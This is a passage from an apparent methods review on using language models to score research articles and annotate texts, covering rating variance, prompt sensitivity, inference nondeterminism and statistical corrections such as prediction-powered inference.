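| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

The averages put all four articles in the right order, although only B's average matches the expert score. The occasional 4 or 2 shows whether the model tends to score an article above or below 3. A majority vote, which made the labels for Liu's questions more consistent, would give every article a 3 and erase their order.

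Real scores bunch together just as much. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, sent the PDFs of 58 articles to Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 times each, and 95.2 percent of the replies gave a 3. A model like this must be run many times before its rare other scores show up. If an article has a 5 percent chance of getting a 4 on each run and otherwise gets a 3, the chance that every run gives a 3 is 77 percent with five runs and 21 percent with 30.

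For a model that varies more, five runs can be enough. Let $v$ be the run-to-run variance of a single score, divided by the variance between articles of the scores that the model would give on average over endless runs. Averaging $N$ runs then multiplies the correlation of a single run by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+v}{1+v/N}}.$$

Gemini's gain of 8 percent with $N = 5$ implies that $v$ is about 0.22. With that value, no number of runs could raise the correlation by more than about 10 percent. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, but it suggests that runs six to thirty would have added very little.

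### Score probabilities

Repeated runs estimate how likely the model is to give each score. Some providers make these probabilities available directly, so a single request can replace many. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4o mini for a score and nothing else, and had the software return the five most likely tokens at each position in the reply. If $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$ at the position where the score appears, the weighted score is

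$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

For one article, the probabilities were 0.9968 for a score of 3, 0.0032 for a 2 and 0.00005 for a 4, which gives a weighted average of 2.997. Repeated runs would almost always have returned 3, so detecting that the average was slightly below 3 would have taken hundreds of runs.

On 96,800 articles, the weighted scores correlated slightly better with the departmental averages than scores from the standard prompt, which lets the model write a report first. The weighted scores were the best of the methods tested in 24 of 34 fields, which contain 98 percent of the articles. Unweighted scores from the short prompt did worse than those from the standard prompt, so the gain came from the probabilities, not the change of prompt.

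Asking the model for its own probabilities failed. Thelwall and Yang requested a percentage for each star level, and in the health and life sciences more than half of the replies were identical: 10 percent for 1*, 20 for 2*, 40 for 3* and 30 for 4*. When the model was limited to a single score for these articles, it gave 3* more than 90 percent of the time.

The method requires token probabilities, which some providers don't release, and it suits models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, the probabilities at the score depend on the reasoning it has just written. The model might reason differently on another run, and a single request can't show that variation.

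### Fifty-eight ways to ask for a score

*Prompt perturbation* tested whether varying the prompt works better than repeating it. Gemma 3 27B scored each of Thelwall's 2,780 articles ten times with each of 58 similar prompts. The prompts replace "score" with "rate", "grade" or "assess", list the permitted scores or leave them out, allow fractions, or mention that the score should be based on the title and abstract. The table shows four groups of prompts. "One wording" is the average correlation with Thelwall's scores when all ten scores come from the same prompt, and "mixed" is the correlation when the ten scores are spread over the wordings in the group.

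| Prompt group | Scores that changed between runs | One wording | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stars, mentions title and abstract | 1.4% | 0.229 | 0.279 |
| Whole stars | 3.1% | 0.348 | 0.373 |
| Half stars listed | 9.1% | 0.355 | 0.368 |
| Whole stars "or a value between" | 29.3% | 0.377 | 0.387 |

Allowing fractions of a star made the scores much less repeatable but the ranking slightly better. With whole stars, Gemma gave a 3 to about 95 percent of the articles in a typical run, so most articles tied. With fractions, it used 14 to 18 different values, so many of the changes between runs must be small, such as from 2.7 to 2.75, though each still counts as a change. Across all the groups with complete data, the one whose scores changed least between runs (0.6 percent) had the lowest correlation (0.167), so a researcher who chose a prompt for its repeatability would have picked the worst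 one.

Mixing the wordings raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.05 in every group with complete data, and in 11 of 15 groups the mixture did at least as well as the best single wording. The comparison is fair because the mixture and the single wordings each use ten scores.

The paper's most impressive gains come from a less even comparison, between the average of 58 answers and a single answer. Five other models answered each of the 58 prompts once, and the average over all the prompts did better than any single prompt. Llama 4 Scout's correlation rose from 0.186 for a typical prompt to 0.446, and Qwen3 32B's from 0.281 to 0.433. Nobody ran a single prompt 58 times on these models, but doing so would probably have produced some of the same gain.

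For the OpenAI model in the test, using score probabilities from a single request achieved about 70 percent of the gain from averaging over all 58 prompts. Its correlation was 0.400 for a typical prompt, 0.486 with probabilities from the same request, and 0.523 for the average over all prompts.

No prompt was best for all models. The wordings that worked best for Gemma tended to work worst for the OpenAI model, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two sets of results. Mentioning the title and abstract lowered Gemma's correlations, but the OpenAI model's best prompt mentioned both. Allowing fractional scores helped Gemma and hurt the OpenAI model. Averaging over several wordings is safer than copying a prompt that did well elsewhere, and it requires no reference values.

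### More runs or more prompts?

A short formula shows when new wordings are worth more than repeats. Suppose a researcher writes $P$ prompts at random from all the reasonable ways to ask, and runs each one $R$ times. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance that the wording adds to an article's score and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs of one prompt. The variance of the article's average score is then

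$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{PR}.$$

Repeating a prompt reduces only the second term. If both variances are 0.04, a budget of twenty requests per article gives these results:

| Plan | Variance from wording | Variance from runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 20 runs | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| 5 prompts, 4 runs each | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 20 prompts, 1 run each | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

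The typical error falls from 0.20 stars with one prompt to 0.10 with five and 0.06 with twenty. But twenty wordings are hard to write without changing the task, and with only one run per prompt, the researcher can't separate variation between prompts from variation between runs. With several runs per prompt, the researcher can estimate $\sigma_r^2$ from the spread within each prompt. Subtracting $\sigma_r^2/R$ from the variance of the prompts' averages then gives an estimate of $\sigma_p^2$.

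Gemma's scores hardly change between runs, so the variance between runs, $\sigma_r^2$, is close to zero and repeating a whole-star prompt gains almost nothing. Repeating the prompt helps more with a model like Gemini 1.5 Flash, but trying a new wording also adds a new run.

None of these plans removes a bias that all the prompts share. In more than 1.6 million requests, Gemma never gave a 1*, although Thelwall had given that score to about 1 percent of the articles. Bias can also depend on topic. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, averaged five scores from each of two models for 73,489 health and life science articles. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, rated virus research relatively higher than Gemma did and machine learning relatively lower. At least one of them must be biased, and averaging five scores did not remove the difference.

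### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of this variation comes from random sampling. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should produce the same reply. In practice, the probabilities can change slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that people commonly assume temperature zero and a fixed random seed are enough to produce identical replies.

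One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. If a machine keeps three digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each step rounds down, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. A language model adds up millions of numbers for each token. The differences are tiny, but they can change the score if a 3 and a 4 are almost equally probable. In a longer reply, one changed word can also change the reasoning that follows.

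Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and a change in batch size may lead the software to add the numbers in a different order. Because of rounding, a researcher's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even when the request is identical. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a fixed group of requests. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified batching as the main cause of this variation.

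Engineers can prevent this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some systems already produce identical output whatever the batch size, though with some overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a way to reduce that overhead by enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it. On a researcher's own machines, the hardware also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), going from two graphics processors to four generally increased the variation, while storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed most of it.

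Thelwall and Yang's data contain a likely example of such a change. They sent one request five times, and four of the replies were identical, character for character. In two of these, the model gave a score of 4 a probability of 18 percent, and in the other two, 8 percent. Sampling can't easily explain the difference, because the model calculates the probabilities before it draws the score, and the text up to that point was the same. Different batches, different hardware or slightly different versions of the model could have caused it. The weighted score was 3.18 in the first pair and 3.08 in the second, so repeating a request a few times is useful even when using score probabilities.

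Finally, a provider can update or withdraw a model, as Thelwall warns. Downloaded weights avoid this problem, but the results can still depend on how the model is run. When Thelwall and Mohammadi ran Gemma 3 27B locally as a check, its correlation was higher than through Google's service, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Anyone who wants others to be able to rerun a scoring study should therefore keep:

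- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the requests
- the full system and user prompts, with each article's text as sent
- the temperature, seed, reasoning level and maximum reply length
- for a local model, the weights file, number precision, software version, graphics processors and batch size
- every raw reply, including unusable ones, and the program that extracted the scores

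The model version is easy to get wrong. *Prompt perturbation* names the OpenAI model as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 in its methods but as 4o-mini in its abstract, which is a different model. The limit on reply length and the rule for extracting scores can also change the results. Gemma's replies were cut off after ten tokens, so an article had no score whenever the reply began with a report instead of a number. For some models, the program averaged the separate scores for originality, significance and rigour if it found no overall score.

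Researchers may not be able to repeat a run exactly on a closed model, even with complete records. They can then check the original scores only against the raw replies, and a new run can test only whether the ranking is similar.

### Evaluations or informed guesses?

Models seem to score articles about as well from the title and abstract as from the full text, even though a title and abstract don't contain enough information to judge rigour. Langfeldt and colleagues tested this on the 58 articles with real ratings from a university department, averaging 30 scores per article. The scores correlated moderately with the ratings, and no input (abstract, full text or PDF) was consistently best. They conclude that the models' ability to score articles is "a guess rather than an evaluation". *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) draws the same conclusion from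 earlier results in which models did better with abstracts than with full texts.

It is hard to dispute that scores based on abstracts are guesses. One ChatGPT report included a request for more detail about the sample and the coding of the data, which the full article provided. An abstract may still be a good basis for a guess, since it summarises claims that have usually passed peer review.

It is less clear that scores based on full texts are also guesses. With 58 articles, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so a real advantage for full texts could easily go unnoticed. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, found that full texts raised the correlation with reviewers' judgements from 0.38 to 0.46 for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models may also have been poor at using long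 documents. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested a different task and found that most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, while the best ones usually did better with full texts. Langfeldt and colleagues ran their tests in March 2025, and current models might benefit more from the full text.

Abstracts and full texts can also lead to different judgements even when the correlations are equal. Thelwall found that GPT-OSS-120B rated machine-learning articles relatively higher from their abstracts than from their full texts, and articles on food quality relatively lower.

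The wording of an abstract may affect its score more than it should. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched 99,245 articles for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "a novel approach". Abstracts with such a phrase scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average, depending on the subject area. In the health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality but only 0.002 for rigour. This pattern would appear if the claims themselves raised the scores, but also if authors mostly claim novelty when their work is new.

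Experiments can separate the two explanations. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by Kaneko (2026), in which a program repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, trying to preserve their meaning, and used the models' own ratings as feedback. Three models gave higher ratings after the paraphrasing, even though they received the full papers and only the abstracts had changed.

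## Label errors that change a study's conclusion

Researchers usually label items so that they can compare groups, for instance to ask whether one field publishes more novel work than another. Some label errors reverse the answer, while others leave it unchanged.

### The same regression with other labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task. The researchers then split each collection of texts into two groups in many ways, either by a known fact, such as the party, or by whether a text contained a certain keyword. This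 gave 2,361 questions of the form "Is this label more common in one group than the other?"

For each question, they ran one regression with human labels and one with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. A model's labels can produce a false difference where the human labels show none, miss a difference, or reverse it. The overall error rate gives equal weight to questions with and without a difference in the human labels:

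$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{false} + \text{missed} + \text{reversed}}{2}.$$

The table shows the rates in percent.

| Source of labels | False | Missed | Reversed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 37 | 7 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| Random labels | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

Stronger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but GPT-4o produced false differences as often as the smallest model did. Perhaps a weak model's labels are so noisy that they hide its biases along with the real effects. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41 percent on average.

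The 31 percent figure counts a change from p = 0.06 to p = 0.04 as a wrong conclusion, although the two results hardly differ. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they were still common far from it. The questions came from systematic splits of the data, so they may not resemble those researchers ask. The models are also old, and the limit of 20 tokens per reply left them no room to reason.

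Newer models probably do better, but there is some evidence that the problem persists. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, had several models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines and bills from the US Congress. Regression coefficients varied widely with the model and the prompt, and some changed sign. The models also included GPT-3.5, which may account for part of the variation.

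A dishonest researcher could do much worse than 31 percent. When Baumann and colleagues picked the most convenient model and prompt, they could produce a significant difference for 94 percent of the questions where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, they could do so for 70 percent. The 94 percent comes from a search through 18 models with at least five prompts each, although their abstract says this takes "just a handful of prompt paraphrases". Even a sound test with a 5 percent false positive rate would produce at least one false positive in 99 percent of cases if it were run 90 independent times. These results are a good argument against choosing among results, but they don't measure how bad the labels are.

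Agreement with the human labels only weakly predicted whether the conclusion would hold. On one essay task, some labels had an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 93 percent and still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. After accounting for accuracy, whether the prompt was brief or detailed explained almost none of the risk of a wrong conclusion, but prompts could still affect that risk by changing accuracy.

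### Shifts of 12 to 85 points

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. According to its abstract, "minor design choices" such as prompt phrasing can shift outcomes by 12 to 85 percentage points. These figures all come from comparisons using a single pair of business model descriptions. For each version of the prompt, a model chose 20 times which of the two was more likely to succeed, and the researchers compared how strongly it favoured one of them.

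| Change to the prompt | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge as an environmental activist instead of the founder | 85 |
| Judge as an environmental activist instead of an investor | 69 |
| Judge as the founder instead of an investor | 16 |
| Ask which is better written instead of more likely to succeed | 13 |
| Add that Elon Musk backs one, instead of an unknown person | 13 |
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | 3 to 28 |

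Only the last row shows prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. An activist and a founder might reasonably disagree about a business, and good writing is a different criterion from likely success. The endorsement adds information rather than rewording the prompt, though its influence is a real flaw if the model should judge the description alone. A shift of 28 points from rewording is still large. But we can't tell from one pair how many items in a real collection would change, because rewording affects close choices much more than clear ones.

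The choice of model mattered more than rewording. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first description every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it only 15 percent of the time. Camuffo and colleagues also report an average kappa of 0.03 between models, but they calculated it over repeated runs on the same pair, so the low value does not by itself show that the models disagree. Two identical models that each pick the first description at random 80 percent of the time would also have a kappa of about zero.

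### Ninety-five percent accurate and still misleading

Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 chemistry papers and 1,000 biology papers to find out which field shares its data more often. The true share is 30 percent in both. Model A mislabels 15 percent of the papers at random. Model B's only mistake is to count "data available on request" as sharing. That phrase appears in 10 percent of the chemistry papers and none of the biology papers.

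| | Accuracy | Chemistry, labelled as sharing | Biology, labelled as sharing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Model A | 85% | 36% | 36% | 0 |
| Model B | 95% | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Model A estimates both rates incorrectly but still gives the correct comparison between them. Model B is far more accurate, yet its labels show a false difference of 10 points. The standard error is 2.1 points, so the p-value is far below 0.001, and adding more papers would make the false result look even more certain.

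In general, the measured difference equals the true difference plus the difference between the groups' average errors. Ludwig and colleagues give the same result for any linear regression with the label as the outcome. If $\beta^*$ is the true coefficient and $\lambda$ is the coefficient from a regression of the label errors on the same variables, the measured coefficient is

$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda.$$

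The formula doesn't include overall accuracy. Random errors also cause harm, usually by making real differences look smaller. With model A's labels, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the effect of label errors using 10,000 invented patient records and a drug whose true coefficient for side effects was 1.0. When the labels were 85 percent accurate and the errors were random, the estimated coefficient was 0.62. When the labels were 94 percent accurate, the estimate was 0.37 if they mostly missed side effects in treated patients and 1.43 if they mostly missed them in untreated patients.

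They then repeated two published studies with labels from eight openly available models. In a trial of a reading programme, human essay scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave 0.19 to 0.35. Noise alone could explain part of the drop. If the effects are in standard deviations, using scores that correlate at 0.7 with the human ones would reduce 0.44 to about 0.3. But the model that agreed best with the human graders didn't give the estimate closest to theirs. The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original labels showed that it does, but labels from two of the eight models reversed the result. The original labels came from crowdworkers, so they may contain errors.

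Errors can change a study's conclusion without making the data look suspicious. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models wrote scripts to prepare survey variables. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced plausible data, but one regression coefficient for income changed from −£38.64 to £10.60. The best model's data reproduced all six coefficients exactly.

### Correcting a rate with 400 checked items

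A researcher can estimate the average error from a random sample of items with reference values and subtract it. Survey statisticians have long used this idea. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general method for machine learning predictions.

Suppose a model marks 30 percent of 10,000 items as positive. The researcher checks 400 of them at random and finds that 36 (9 percent of those checked) are false positives and 12 (3 percent) are false negatives. The model's rate is therefore too high by an estimated 6 points, and the corrected rate is

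$$0.30 - (0.09 - 0.03) = 0.24.$$

For the standard error, let $f$ be the model's label and $y$ the reference label, each 0 or 1. The error $f - y$ is 1 for 9 percent of the items, −1 for 3 percent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $0.12 - 0.06^2 = 0.1164$. The variance of the model's labels is $0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.21$. With $n$ checked items and $N$ items in total,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1164}{400} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.018.$$

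| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1 to 30.9% |
| 400 checked items alone | 24% | 2.1 points | 19.8 to 28.2% |
| Corrected | 24% | 1.8 points | 20.5 to 27.5% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and the only one that is badly wrong. Without the model's labels, the researcher would have to check about 585 items to get a standard error of 1.8 points, so using the labels saves about 185 checks.

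The correction can also make the estimate worse than one from the checked items alone. It helps only if the model's errors vary less than the reference labels do. For a label with true rate $p$, this roughly means that the model's error rate must be below $p(1-p)$. If 24 percent of the items are positive, the limit is about 18 percent. If only 5 percent are positive, the limit is just under 5 percent, and a program that always answers "no" nearly meets it, with an error rate of 5 percent.

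A refinement reduces this risk by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$. In the notation of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), slightly adapted, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar f_{\text{unchecked}} + \overline{(y - \lambda f)}_{\text{checked}}.$$

A weight of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the checked items. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. With a large sample, the best weight never gives a larger standard error than the checked items alone. For small samples, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data that the correlation between predictions and reference values must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ to improve on the checked items alone. That threshold is 0.05 with 400 checked items but 0.21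 with 25.

### Corrected labels in a regression

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies the correction to each item, so that the researcher can use the results in a regression. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that item $i$ was chosen for checking, and $R_i$ is 1 if it was chosen and 0 otherwise, the corrected label is

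$$\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i).$$

The term $g_i$ is a prediction of the reference label, based on the model's label and any other useful information. In the simplest case, it is just the model's label. With 400 checks among 10,000 items, $\pi_i$ is 0.04, so each observed error counts 25 times. A checked false positive gets a corrected label of −24, a checked false negative gets 25, and every other item keeps its label. The sum is $3{,}000 - 36 \cdot 25 + 12 \cdot 25 = 2{,}400$, which is again 24 percent of the items.

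Values like −24 make no sense as labels for single items. The method corrects averages and regression coefficients, so it can't help a chemist who needs to know which molecules belong in group 4. Its advantage is that items can have different probabilities of being checked. A researcher can check more of the rare positives, for example, as long as every item's probability is known and above zero.

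For a linear regression, Ludwig and colleagues describe a simpler method. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the variables of interest, regresses the errors in the checked sample on the same variables, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (The printed formula has a plus sign, but the accompanying text and the derivation require a minus.) Suppose the researcher with the 2,000 papers checks 200 from each field and finds that model B's rate is 10 points too high in chemistry and correct in biology. The corrected difference between the fields is 0, with a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 points using the 400 checked papers alone.

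Free software exists for both methods. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* comes with notebooks that demonstrate the packages ppi_py and dsl.

### Are the model's labels worth keeping?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, which differ in how they choose texts for human labelling, use the human labels and select the model. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without any correction, still produced false differences for 30 to 38 percent of the questions. One correction method reduced this to about 5 percent with only 100 human labels. But in the corrected analyses, the share of real differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20 percent.

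Ludwig and colleagues got a more favourable result. They drew samples of 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them and corrected the models' labels. For every combination of model, prompt, topic and variable, the corrected coefficient had a smaller average squared error than the coefficient estimated from the 250 human-labelled bills alone.

The share of texts with human labels helps reconcile the two studies. The 250 bills were only 5 percent of the sample, so the model's labels could add a lot of information. In the other study, no collection had more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of each and sometimes more than half. The human-only analysis also had an advantage because it shared those labels with the full analysis that served as the standard. Differences were missed partly because intervals that reflect the real uncertainty are too wide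 to detect small effects.

Adding a model's labels to a set of checked texts improves an estimate more when the model is more accurate. Egami and colleagues estimated how common each label was in 17 collections, using 100 checked texts from each. For misinformation, where the model was 78 percent accurate, the typical error was 9.2 points with the model's uncorrected labels, 5.0 with the checked texts alone and 4.3 after correcting the model's labels with the checked texts. For toxicity, where the model was 57 percent accurate, the error was 5.0 with the checked texts alone and 4.9 after correction. That model is long out of date, so the gains should now be larger on many tasks. If a researcher can check a large part of the collection, using only those items is simpler and loses little accuracy.

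### The best of twenty prompts

Before labelling a whole collection, researchers often try several prompts on some reference items and keep the one with the highest score. That score overstates the prompt's true accuracy, because each score depends partly on luck with the particular items, and choosing the highest favors prompts that were lucky.

Suppose all the prompts have a true accuracy of 80 percent. On 100 items, each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the scores vary independently, the best one will exceed 80 percent by these amounts on average:

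| Prompts tried | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 9.0 points | 4.5 points |

With 20 prompts and 100 items, the researcher would report 87 or 88 percent for a prompt that is no better than the others. Real scores are correlated to some extent because all the prompts are tested on the same items. If the correlation is 0.5, the inflation falls from 7.5 points to 5.3. Testing the highest-scoring prompt once on new items removes the inflation, but it starts to return if the researcher looks at the new score, revises the prompt and tests again on those items.

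The same problem affects the correction, because the chosen prompt tends to make fewer errors on the items used to choose it than on the rest. A correction based on those items is therefore too small. Song and colleagues show a stronger form of this problem with house prices, where training a prediction model on the same data later used to correct it made the confidence intervals too narrow. Choosing among a few prompts fits the data much less closely than training a model does, but using separate items to choose the prompt and to estimate the correction avoids the problem.

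### A validation procedure

For a collection of 10,000 items and a budget of 600 reference values, a reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. **Fix the criterion.** Write down what counts as positive, including the borderline cases, and which groups the study will compare. Have two people label a few dozen practice items and clarify the text where they disagree.
2. **Sample at random.** Draw the 600 items from the whole collection and have people label them without seeing the model's answers. If some kinds of item get more checks, record the probabilities.
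3. **Choose on one part.** Use 200 of the items to choose the model and prompt. This is also the place for masking controls and simple baselines like those in the recipe study.
4. **Test once on the other part.** Freeze the prompt, label all 10,000 items and compare the labels with the remaining 400 reference values. Report false positives and false negatives separately for each group, and use these 400 items for the correction.
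5. **Report the spread.** Repeat the whole analysis with several other reasonable prompts and at least one other model, and publish every result. The Prompt Stability Score covers agreement on the labels, but not what happens to the conclusion.

In the natural sciences, the second step is the hardest. Molecules with a published solubility aren't a random sample of all molecules, because somebody had a reason to measure them. If a model does better on these molecules, a correction based on them will be too small. The researcher then has to measure some randomly chosen molecules or limit the claim to the kind of molecule that has been measured. The molecule search in LLMAT avoids this problem by measuring molecules as it goes and using only measured values to decide whether to drop a group.

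The fourth step needs enough checked items in each group. With 50 checked items in each of two groups, and errors in the same direction on 10 percent of them, the difference between the groups' average errors has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a bias like model B's could easily go undetected.

The fifth step matters most for large collections. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the error from the choice of prompt doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. In the example with 10,000 items, the uncorrected rate's standard error of 0.5 points reflects only the variation between items. If the rate also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for a single prompt is about 2.1 points. The choice of model can matter more than the wording. In Messing's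 analysis of safety ratings, the judging model contributed 44 percent of the variance of the average, and the wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 percent.

Ludwig and colleagues note that, after correction, the results from every prompt estimate the same quantity. The corrected results should therefore lie much closer together than the uncorrected ones. A wide spread among the corrected results suggests a mistake, such as a sample that isn't random. They will still differ a little by chance, so a researcher can mislead readers by reporting only the most convenient one.

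### When the reference values are wrong too

All of this assumes that the reference values are correct. Baumann and colleagues tried to justify that assumption by removing every text on which the human annotators disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the hardest texts, which a real study would have to label. Their error rates could therefore be lower than those in ordinary collections of texts.

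Errors in the reference values lower a model's apparent accuracy. For yes-or-no labels, let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $q$ that of the reference labels. If their errors are independent, the two agree on a share

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

of the items. With reference labels that are 90 percent accurate, a perfect model scores 90 percent and a model with 95 percent accuracy scores 86. If the model and the annotators fall for the same misleading phrases, agreement will instead be too high.

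The direction of the errors affects the correction more than their number does. Random errors in a measured purity average to zero, so they widen the interval but don't shift the estimate. Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel only if false positives and false negatives are equally common. If the annotators wrongly accept 4 percent of the items and wrongly reject 1 percent, the corrected rate will be 3 points too high, and more checking by the same people will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Comparing labels from two independent annotators can show how large this bias might be, unless both misread the criterion in the same way. For measured values, repeating some measurements with a second method serves the same purpose.

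Some criteria have no true value, so annotators cannot get them wrong. A researcher might then define the concept as whatever a particular model answers to a particular prompt, which makes the labels correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues object that such a study would have to be redone with every new model, and ask what anyone would have learned if 60 percent of models and prompts gave a positive relationship and 40 percent a negative one. When reasonable versions of the criterion disagree like this, the researcher should report the disagreement as a result instead of choosing one version.
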